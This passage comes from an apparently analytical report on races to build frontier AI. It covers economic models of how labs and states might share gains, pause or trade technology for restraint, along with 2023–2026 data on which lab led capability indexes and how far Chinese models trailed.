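Tan's result also depends on the assumption that if one party waits, the other will deploy anyway with the same risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a very different conclusion by modeling two firms that watch each other and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium but "pacing" is, in which both firms keep the frontier in step with safety knowledge. In between, either can be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

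So the risk of catastrophe can deter a firm that expects its rival to hold back if it does. Deterrence is harder if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh found that a longer delay between building a capability and revealing it makes cheating more attractive, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A sharing agreement could help by making that lead less valuable. It is probably most useful when monitoring is poor, although poor monitoring also makes it harder to tell how much there is to share.

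### How much time sharing might buy

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that racing also gives researchers less time to study each generation of AI before the next arrives, so they know less about safety at every level of capability.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this effect. Its model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing capacity to use for making AI more capable. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Slowing down gives safety research more time to reduce the danger.

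Gan compared a race between labs to a common rule, under which all the labs spend the same share on capability research and choose that share to maximize their joint payoff. Gan also considered an intermediate case with no contest, where speed does not affect who gets the prize.

| Case | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race for the whole prize | 18 months | 75% |
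| Labs share half the prize equally | 29 months | 49% |
| Labs share the whole prize equally (no contest) | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The middle two cases are equivalent to sharing agreements, though Gan doesn't describe them that way. In the baseline, each of the three labs has a stake of 1 unit whoever wins, and the winner also gets a prize of 3 units. The total is 6 units, half of which depends on the contest. Suppose the labs agree to divide half the prize equally. Each then has a stake of 1.5 units whoever wins, and only 1.5 units, a quarter of the total, depend on the contest. The winner ends up with 3 units instead of 4, and each loser with 1.5 instead of 1.

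What matters to a lab is how much risk another month of delay would have to remove to make the delay worthwhile. In Gan's baseline it is about 8.25% a month. Of this, 0.75% comes from the ordinary preference for earlier rewards, which counts three times over because each lab takes account of only a third of the danger it creates. The other 7.5% comes from the contest, and is the product of three numbers:

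0.075 (how strongly speed affects the odds) × 2 (rivals) × 0.5 (the contested part of the total) = 7.5%

Sharing half the prize reduces the last number to 0.25. Gan's case of a contest that is "half as decisive" halves the first number instead. Either change lowers the contest part to 3.75%, so both lead to the same race, with a takeoff period of 29.4 months and a 49% probability of catastrophe. Gan's separate calculation with a smaller prize confirms this, giving a probability of 48.7%.

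Even if the labs share the whole prize, disaster is twice as likely as under a common rule on speed, because each lab still ignores the danger it creates for the other two, however the winnings are divided. If the labs could enforce a speed rule, it would reduce the danger more than sharing money would. The White House Accord contains no such rule, and in Gan's model the accord would leave the motive to race unchanged.

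These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from scenario assumptions by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to spend half of their computing capacity on capability research. The large effect of the contest is therefore partly a result of these assumptions. If the probability of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25%, ending the contest reduces it to about 10%, and the common rule reduces it to about 4%. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10% for catastrophic outcomes, but Gan's model cannot reproduce the assumed race when the starting probability is below about 12%. Slowing down also helps only if researchers use the time to make AI safer, because otherwise a longer takeoff would prolong the danger.

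The labs could share knowledge instead of money. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings on capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. They would slow down to the pace of the common rule. In practice, a lab would publish late or keep some of its work private, which would restore part of the advantage of going faster. Foreign rivals could read the findings too, which the model leaves out.

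### What happens when rivals pool their research

Companies have long pooled their research in joint ventures, though they may still compete for customers. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), d'Aspremont and Jacquemin asked whether such cooperation leads to more research or less. In their model, two companies first pay for research that cuts their production costs, then compete in the market. Part of what each company learns leaks to the other.

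Whether cooperation raises or lowers research spending depends on how much of the benefit leaks to the other company. If little leaks, a company's research mostly helps it take customers from its rival. Companies that coordinate their research take account of this harm and spend less. If a lot leaks, each company's research helps the other on balance, and cooperation makes both spend more. The dividing line in this model is a leak of one half. A company's profit rises with twice its own cost saving minus its rival's, so if the rival's research saves the rival 1 unit and the company half a unit, the company's profit doesn't change. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin restated the result for small leaks in an erratum because a reversed inequality sign in the original had obscured it.

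This suggests that a joint venture between AI labs would not necessarily slow the race. Coordinating capability research should make labs do less of it if they can keep most of their methods secret. But if methods leak quickly, coordination could make them do more, because each lab would no longer hold back for fear of helping its rivals. Coordinated labs should spend more on safety research than they would alone, because a technique that prevents accidents at one lab often works at another.

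Members also have to agree on research budgets. *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) compares ventures that only share results with ventures that also set budgets jointly. When members share all their results but set their own budgets, technology improves less than if they had worked separately, and prices are higher, because each member has less reason to pay for research that its competitors will get for free. Consumers do best when members share results and set budgets jointly, and *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) notes that companies' profits are also highest in this case.

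Free-riding of this kind would be welcome if it slowed a dangerous race, but it would harm a joint safety project. The public repository planned in the Paris Declaration is vulnerable to it because the signatories agreed to publish results but did not agree how much each would spend producing them. Members of a safety project could avoid this problem by each agreeing to contribute a fixed amount of money, staff or computing capacity.

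Companies may also join research joint ventures to collude. The ventures let them share risks and costs, but people who meet regularly to plan research can also talk about prices. In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, Sovinsky tested whether firms join for this reason, using a change in American antitrust policy that made collusion less attractive without affecting the benefits of research. Firms became less likely to join ventures afterwards, which suggests that some had joined partly to collude. The evidence comes from industries such as telecommunications and oil, where no company expected to win control of the future, so it's better evidence about the temptation to collude than about how AI labs would behave in a race.

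American law tries to allow joint research while preventing collusion. Under a 1984 act, courts judge research joint ventures by a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harm to competition, rather than treating them as automatically illegal. Members that notify the authorities are also liable only for actual damages in a private lawsuit, not triple damages. Gan suggests treating standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output.

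An agreement to share profits would be harder to defend. It would slow the race by reducing what a company gains from taking a rival's business, but competition for business also keeps prices down. If two AI companies each received half of their combined profits, neither would gain much by charging its customers less. Sharing only profits above a very high level would reduce this problem, because the companies would still compete for everything below it.

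### Joint AI projects and the rivals outside them

Some people want to go further and replace competing AI projects with a joint one. Proposals for an international laboratory often use the name "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries founded together. If the members jointly owned what the laboratory built, their shares would determine in advance how the gains were divided. The members would also have a common interest in taking enough time, since none could finish ahead of the others.

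The proposals with the most support in 2026 are more modest. In September Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed the idea. In an open letter, over 1,300 computer scientists asked Washington to back international work on the tools that pacing would need. Companies would slow down together without sharing ownership, so the winner's prize would remain intact and each company would still have a motive to cheat. Critics of pacing say that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the companies already in front. That objection applies at least as strongly to a joint project.

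In Gan's model, going from three racing labs to two reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, almost as much as sharing half the prize. Competition policy might favour stopping at two, because Kamien and Zang found that two competing research ventures sometimes lead to lower prices than a single industry-wide one. But the two ventures would still race each other, which could make them less safe than a single venture.

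A joint project that leaves out a strong rival may achieve little. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, enmity is 0.5, and everyone knows the scores. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, which is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If the top two teams merge and are no more capable together than the leader was alone, their lead over the third team is 0.2, and safety rises only to 0.4. An agreement between the top two to split the winnings evenly would have the same effect, since the third team would still want to overtake them. To reach full safety, the merged team would need a lead of 0.5, and so a capability of at least 1.3. Pooling staff and computing capacity might achieve this, but the third team might respond by finding partners of its own.

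The strongest company may be the hardest to bring into an agreement. It can gain more by keeping a smaller rival out than by sharing what it knows, and if it is far enough ahead, it can already be careful without losing its lead. It might still join if it worried about being overtaken or about what its rivals would build, but it would probably ask for more than an equal share.

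## What happens to the gains from a deal as a leader emerges

News about who is ahead can leave everyone worse off, even if it is true and free. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) shows how information can have this effect, using the example of an economy that produces only corn.

### News before signing and after

Suppose one farmer owns a field on a hill and another owns one in a valley. In a wet summer the hill farmer harvests 160 bushels and the valley farmer 40, and in a dry summer the yields are reversed. Wet and dry summers are equally likely, and both farmers have logarithmic utility, so each would accept a guaranteed 80 bushels (the square root of 160 × 40) in place of the gamble. If they agree in spring to split their combined harvest equally, each gets 100 bushels whatever the weather.

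Suppose that, before the farmers have agreed to share, a forecaster who is never wrong announces that the summer will be wet. The hill farmer no longer wants to share, and no one else will insure the valley farmer against a loss that is now certain. Before the announcement, neither farmer knew which of them it would favour, so if they expect to hear it before they sign, each is back to a gamble worth 80 bushels. Each would pay up to 20 bushels to keep the forecaster quiet until they had signed. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse people would likewise pay a well-informed outsider to say nothing before they trade. Economists call this loss of insurance the Hirshleifer effect.

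The forecast does this harm only if it arrives before the farmers sign. Once they have signed, it doesn't change what either of them will eat, as long as the hill farmer keeps the agreement.

Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, found that better public information can hurt people who share risks in competitive markets. Before the news arrives, the prospect of it makes all of them worse off if the economy has a "representative agent", meaning that its demand for goods in each possible future is the same as that of one imaginary person who owns everything. The farmers meet this condition because they have the same beliefs and the same logarithmic utility, although the hill farmer gains once the news comes. Schlee also found that the imaginary owner is indifferent to the information, even though it makes all the real people worse off. The total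 harvest is 200 bushels with or without the forecast, so someone who looked only at the total would see no harm in it. An official who judged news about AI by its effect on world output could make the same mistake.

### How the surplus shrinks

News harms two governments in a similar way to a competitive market. In the two-power example, the surplus at even odds is 9,800 units. Suppose both sides are waiting for news that is equally likely to move the American win probability to 0.9 or 0.1. Either way, the surplus will fall to 6,016 units. If the news settles who will win, no surplus is left to divide, because the winner would want all 10,000 units.

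As long as the two sides share the same beliefs, waiting for news can only reduce the expected surplus. The appendix to *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* proves this from two facts, which lead to the result in three steps:

1. **The win probability does not drift.** If both sides expected the news to raise *p* on average, they would already have raised their estimate. Today's *p* is therefore the average of the values it might take tomorrow.
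2. **The certainty equivalents rise on average.** Suppose that the news will raise or lower *p* by *d*, with equal chances. On average, this multiplies each side's certainty equivalent by ½(10^(4*d*) + 10^(−4*d*)). This is the average of a number and its reciprocal, so it is more than 1 unless *d* is zero.
3. **The surplus falls on average.** The two sides now need more between them to give up the race, but the total is still 10,000 units. When *d* is 0.4, the multiplier is about 19.9. The 200 units they needed at even odds become 3,984, which leaves 6,016.

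The second step works because the surplus is concave in *p*, meaning its graph bends downward everywhere. Its second derivative, −16(ln 10)²(10^(4*p*) + 10^(4(1 − *p*))), is always negative. By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a concave function is never more than its value at the average, so the proof extends to news with any number of possible outcomes. The result also holds for any other risk-averse utility function, but only if the size of the prize is fixed. For example, news that AI was worth ten times as much as everyone had thought could increase the surplus.

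News can also increase the surplus by making the race closer. If *p* is 0.8, the surplus is 8,409 units. A fall to 0.7 would raise it to 9,353, and a rise to 0.9 would lower it to 6,016. The average of those two outcomes is 7,685, which is less than the surplus before the news.

The drop in the surplus can be a poor measure of what the two sides lose by delaying, because they may still sign a deal after the news. The table shows what different plans are worth to each side before the news, when the odds are even.

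| Plan | What each side ends up with | Certainty equivalent beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Sign now and split evenly | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Wait until *p* is 0.9 or 0.1, then split the surplus evenly | 6,989 or 3,011 | 4,587 |
| Wait until *p* is 0.9 or 0.1, then divide by the odds | 9,000 or 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wait until the winner is certain | 10,000 or 1 | 100 |

A delay that still ends in a generous deal costs each side about 8%. A delay that ends without one costs 98%.

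When one side is already ahead, it may gain from waiting. Suppose *p* is 0.8, news will move it to 0.9 or 0.7, and the two sides always split the surplus evenly. The favourite would get 5,789 units by signing now, but waiting is worth 6,091 to it. The weaker side would get 4,211 by signing now, and waiting is worth only 3,759 to it. The weaker side could therefore offer the favourite an extra 375 units to sign now, which would leave both better off than waiting.

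### What counts as news in AI

Public evaluations of AI models are probably the closest equivalent to the farmers' forecast. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, the model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. The gap was wider on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, where DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Anyone who had relied on DeepSeek's figures had reason to raise their estimate of the chance that the US would win.

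A lead measured in months is hard to convert into a probability of winning. A country that is eight months behind might catch up, and Beijing may not trust an American agency's evaluation. A new release also shows only what a company can do now, and the company may have better models that it hasn't released. Disclosures about computing capacity are a better guide to the future. If a company reveals how much capacity it has ordered for the coming years, its rivals can judge how fast it expects to grow.

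Evaluations also help people make better decisions. Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, call this benefit the Blackwell effect and weigh it against the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer had made the same point with an example in which people can invest some of their corn. If they know which state of the world is coming, they can all invest in the crop that will pay off. For AI, these decisions would include delaying a dangerous model, strengthening defences against cyberattacks, or retraining workers.

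The two-power example gives a rough comparison of these effects. Suppose a catastrophe would leave each power with 1 unit, whatever they had agreed. If they wait for the news and then split the surplus evenly, each side's expected utility without a catastrophe falls only from 3.70 to 3.66. Safety tests that brought this news would make up for the lost insurance if they reduced the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point. But if the news ended the negotiations, expected utility without a catastrophe would fall to 2, and even tests that eliminated a 45% chance of catastrophe would not quite offset that loss.

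This is a strong argument for signing early but a weak one for keeping test results secret. Rivals who sign first can publish all their results afterwards without losing any insurance. Rivals who haven't signed could still publish a model's dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, without ranking it against its competitors, though those abilities would also reveal something about how advanced the model is.

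Rivals may spend more to find out who is ahead than the information is worth to society. Hirshleifer gives the example of a horse race that costs $100 to run, when knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. If several owners are each sure that their own horse will win, they will pay for the race together. AI companies that all expect to top the rankings have a similar reason to pay for comparisons.

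### Why a pause depends on the lead differently

A deal works as insurance against losing only while no one knows who will win, but even a leader who is certain to win can lose everything in a catastrophe. News about the lead can make a catastrophe more or less likely by changing how hard states compete. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that states compete less if they learn they are far apart and more if they learn they are close.

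*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which harms each state by *C*. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Racing while the other state pauses gives a state the same boost as adding 0.15 to its lead.

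Let *P* be the frontrunner's chance of winning if both pause. It equals 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the lead and σ is how uncertain the technology is. If its rival pauses, each state prefers to pause too when:

- frontrunner: *C* ≥ *K*(1 − *P*) − 1
- laggard: *C* ≥ *KP* − 1

Here *K* is *W*(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))/0.15, or about 5.18 when the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. A larger lead raises *P*, so it lowers the frontrunner's threshold and raises the laggard's. A frontrunner that would probably win anyway gains little by racing, while a laggard that pauses gives up its best chance of catching up. At equal capability both thresholds are about 1.6. With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner would pause whatever the cost of catastrophe, *C*, but the laggard would pause only if *C* were at least 3.6.

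A lead can make a pause more likely or less likely. If *C* is 5, equally matched states might both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other, but with a lead of 0.1, pausing is the only stable outcome. If *C* is 2, the same lead makes both states race.

Roussel and colleagues don't consider a deal in which the winner gives the loser a share *t* of the prize, but one is easy to add. The laggard's condition then becomes *C* ≥ *KP*(1 − 2*t*) − (1 − *t*). The table uses *C* = 2 and assumes that the winner keeps its promise.

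| Lead | Outcome without a deal | Smallest share that makes a joint pause stable | Frontrunner's payoff without a deal | Frontrunner's payoff with that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both pause or both race | None needed | 0.50 or 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | Both race | 12% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | Only the frontrunner pauses | 19% | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | Only the frontrunner pauses | 23% | 0.90 | 0.76 |

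As the lead grows, the laggard needs a larger share before it will pause. Under the insurance deal, by contrast, the weaker side will accept less as its odds get worse. The frontrunner benefits from offering enough to secure a pause when its lead is 0.1 or 0.2, but not at 0.4, because the laggard is then too unlikely to overtake it. Even at a lead of 0.1, a pause requires some trust, because both states racing remains a stable outcome unless the loser's share is at least 24%.

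The model is simple, and these payments depend on the chosen values of *C* and σ. Each state chooses only once, so neither can respond if the other breaks the pause. Uncertainty helps both a pause and an insurance deal. When σ doubles to 0.2, the threshold for equally matched states falls from about 1.6 to 0.8.

### Trading technology for restraint

The leader could offer the laggard knowledge instead of money. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a race that may last many rounds. Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its own research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it passes an older one to the laggard. The gap between them stays the same until the leader reaches "transformative AI", the breakthrough that ends the race. If either side cheats, they go back to racing.

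In one case that Stafford and Trager work through, a deal is possible only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more, the leader sees so little threat that it would rather keep its discoveries. This pattern, which they call the Goldilocks effect, appears when ordinary advances in AI are moderately valuable. If the advances are worth less, a laggard far enough behind will stop racing, sometimes without being offered anything. If the advances are worth too much, no deal is possible whatever the size of the lead.

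The Goldilocks effect also requires high stakes, because a leader that would suffer little by losing has no reason to share. In the worked case, the loser suffers a loss of 4 in every round after the race. When Stafford and Trager reduce this to 1, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would not offer one. This suggests that two kinds of sharing could conflict. A promise to compensate the loser makes losing less harmful, which could remove the leader's reason to share its technology.

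Paying the laggard money to stop research can also fail because the gap then keeps growing until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal from the start. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race, but in some cases in the model only money works.

Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries negotiated after everyone knew who had the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that several of the countries that objected could build such weapons within a decade. The final 1968 treaty added a promise to share civilian nuclear technology. Some scholars deny that this was a bargain, and some evidence suggests that civilian assistance made countries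 more likely to seek weapons. Still, the negotiations show that a leader may make concessions to a rival it has already beaten if that rival could still become dangerous.

### Which deals each lead permits

The table puts the two-power example and the moratorium model on a rough common scale, using the frontrunner's chance of winning if both sides pause. The leads are the same as before, and *C* is again 2.

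| Frontrunner's chance of winning | Insurance surplus, out of 10,000 | Payment for a joint pause |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | Unnecessary if each side trusts the other |
| 73% | 9,148 | Worthwhile for both sides |
| 88% | 6,661 | Worthwhile for both sides |
| 98% | 1,525 | Too expensive for the frontrunner |

When the race is close, insurance offers the largest gains and the two sides can split the prize evenly. Trading technology for restraint may be impossible, because the laggard still hopes to win. With a moderate lead, all three kinds of deal can work, although the frontrunner will probably want more than half of the prize. The frontrunner also has the most reason to offer something in return for restraint at this stage, while its rival could still overtake it.

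With a very large lead, the insurance surplus is small and the frontrunner has little reason to buy off a competitor. It may still share technology if an accident in the laggard's research could harm both of them. Even that is unnecessary in some cases in the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, where a laggard that is not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Once one side is certain to win and its rival can no longer cause a catastrophe, the winner gains nothing from any of these deals.

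Close rivals therefore have good reason to agree on how to share the gains from AI before they negotiate over technology. As the gap between them grows, the leader will become less willing to insure its rival, but trading technology for restraint may become possible only after a gap has opened.

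## How uncertain AI leadership has been from 2023 to 2026

How much rivals can gain by signing a sharing agreement now depends on how close the race is. The race among companies has been close since early 2024, and the lab with the best public model has changed about eleven times since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The race between countries has been less open. By the same measure, an American lab has led throughout, and the best Chinese model has trailed by about seven months on average.

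### Which company has had the best model

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The table lists each release that took the record from another lab. The last two rows draw on *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

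| Release | Lab | Model | Score | Days until another lab took the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 136.6 | 200 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 16 |
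| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 147.1 | 216 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | about 86 |
| Early September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | about 67 |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | – |

That makes eleven changes of leader. Globaia, using Epoch's data, counts twelve. Small revisions to the scores can change the total, and so can ties, such as the one between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in October.

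The race was less open than eleven changes of lead suggest. OpenAI held the record score for 81% of the time between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic for 16% and Google for 3%. Until the summer of 2026, rivals mostly took the lead for a few weeks and then lost it to OpenAI's next release. Many of the changes are also uncertain, because in eight of the first nine, Epoch's 90% ranges for the old and new leaders' scores overlap. The exception is o1-mini, one of the first models to reason at length before answering.

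Other indexes sometimes rank a different model first. In September, Epoch put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, while Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it five points behind on its own scale. Lee's breakdown suggests they may disagree because they weight skills differently, since Astra set a record on mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reversed that order on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology.

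How far the runners-up trail the leader is a steadier measure than which lab leads. The next table takes each lab's best released model as of a given date and shows how many months earlier a lab had first reached that model's score on Epoch's index.

| Date | Leader | Second lab | Third lab | Best Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | OpenAI | Anthropic, 9.6 | Mistral, 9.6 | 01.AI, 9.6 |
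| Mid-2024 | Anthropic | OpenAI, 1.6 | Google, 2.7 | Alibaba, 15.6 |
| End of 2024 | OpenAI | Google, 3.6 | Anthropic, 3.6 | DeepSeek, 3.6 |
| Mid-2025 | OpenAI | Google, 2.5 | Anthropic, 3.0 | DeepSeek, 6.4 |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI | Google, 1.4 | Anthropic, 4.8 | DeepSeek, 8.5 |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI, 2.2 | Google, 6.6 | Alibaba, 6.6 |

Identical figures in a row mean that a single release, such as GPT-4, passed several rivals at once. The median lag is about 2.4 months for second place and 4.2 for third. Third place had been falling further behind, but Google recovered in the autumn. By late October its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, three points behind the joint leaders. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, said this was the closest Google had come to the frontier since February.

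### The gap between the United States and China

According to Epoch AI, American labs built every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months. The gap has since narrowed. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3, a level OpenAI had reached 133 days earlier.

America's lead over the best Chinese model shrank from about five months to a little over four between April and July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested a much larger change by contrasting CAISI's April estimate that DeepSeek was eight months behind with Kimi K3's later win over Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a ranking by the evaluation company Arena. But DeepSeek did not have China's best model in April. Epoch's scores put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight and a half months behind, close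 to CAISI's estimate, but put Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, only five months behind.

According to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), the performance gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed" and the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. This conflicts with Epoch's index, which no Chinese model has ever led. Stanford evidently used a different measure, since it ranked Anthropic first in March 2026, when OpenAI led Epoch's index.

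Comparisons of open and closed models also bear on the two countries, because the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched what Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until the next release. Kimi's was 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot launched the model on its paid service, and 64 days on 4 November, when it published the weights. Willison (2026) describes the October launch in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

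The measured gap can depend more on the choice of test than on the choice of date. *DeepSeek-V3*, from December 2024, was 9.8 months behind on the index that *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses, and 3.5 months behind on Epoch's. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a public test, intentionally or not. The gap can also look larger or smaller depending on whether it is measured in points or months. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, but their average deficit of eight points amounts to almost seven months of progress at the recent rate.

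The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking and defence. The best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April), and well below the two leaders, which both scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. Still, this gap is probably more relevant to a decisive strategic advantage than a general score is, because a state could use superior hacking directly against a rival's defences.

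The gap between the United States and China is widest in computing capacity. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. American limits on chip exports partly explain this, though smugglers have got around them to some extent. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data that suggest about $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia, and research that finds China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. DW reports that Chinese companies responded to the limits by building dozens of open models on "good enough" technology. This has kept them within months of the frontier, which suggests that seven times the computing capacity has given the United States a smaller lead than one might expect.

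The American advantage in chips could produce a larger lead later. In Gan's model of the takeoff period, a lab with half the research capacity takes 22 months to complete the period instead of 18. The delay is small because capacity keeps growing, so a slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches each later stage. Applying the same formula to a country with a seventh of the capacity gives about 30 months, so two countries that began the period together would finish about a year apart. This calculation treats each country as a single lab, although neither is one. A Chinese lab that concentrated its country's chips could face a smaller disadvantage against any one American company.

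### What the labs have not released

All of these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Labs train models months before they sell them and may use the strongest ones for their own research in the meantime. Raschka notes that closed labs may have reached Kimi's level with private models before the dates he used. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and the public access on 13 October.

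Public releases misstate the gap only if rivals hold models back for different lengths of time. Suppose an American lab holds a model for four months before releasing it and a Chinese lab holds one for a month. If the public gap is four months, the real gap is seven. The public gap can also overstate the real one, if the lab that seems to be behind is still testing a better model.

In the forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one commenter puts the gap in spring 2026 at under two months, but only by leaving out Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Another objects that a lab's best internal model is what matters in a race where AI improves itself. The objection seems right for a sharing agreement that pays out after a decisive win, since a country would win with its best models whether or not it sells them. If so, each side also knows its own position better than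 its rival's.

Short public leads between companies are even weaker evidence of who is really ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra within days of each other in September, and either lab might have had its model ready first.

### Forecasts of who will lead

Forecasts tend to cover leaderboard rankings, which are easy to check, rather than the final outcome of the race. The State of AI Report has a forecast page on whether a Chinese model will take first place on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. At the page's last update, before the forecast's grading in October 2026, Chinese models had reached the top five but none had taken and held first place. Prediction markets that pay out on a leaderboard's order on a set date have the same limitation, because a trader can correctly predict who will be first on 31 December without having a view on who will control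 AI in 2035.

A crude way to forecast who will hold Epoch's record in exactly one year is to pick the lab that holds it now. That forecast would have been right on 62% of days from March 2023 to early November 2025. But OpenAI led so often that any two days picked at random from the whole period would have the same leader about 69% of the time, so knowing who led on a particular day added nothing to knowing that OpenAI usually led. Neither Anthropic nor Google held the record a year after any day on which it led.

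The same exercise for countries puts the United States first every time. Fewer than four years of data cannot show that this will continue, especially since the gap roughly halved between the end of 2025 and July 2026. But a Chinese negotiator has less evidence that the leader can be overtaken than an American company's competitor does.

### Whether leads compound

A lead of a few months would matter far more if it compounded, because the leading lab could use its model to speed up the research needed to build a still better one. The labs gave conflicting evidence on this in 2026.

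In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's strong results to more computing capacity and organizational investment. A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google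 DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

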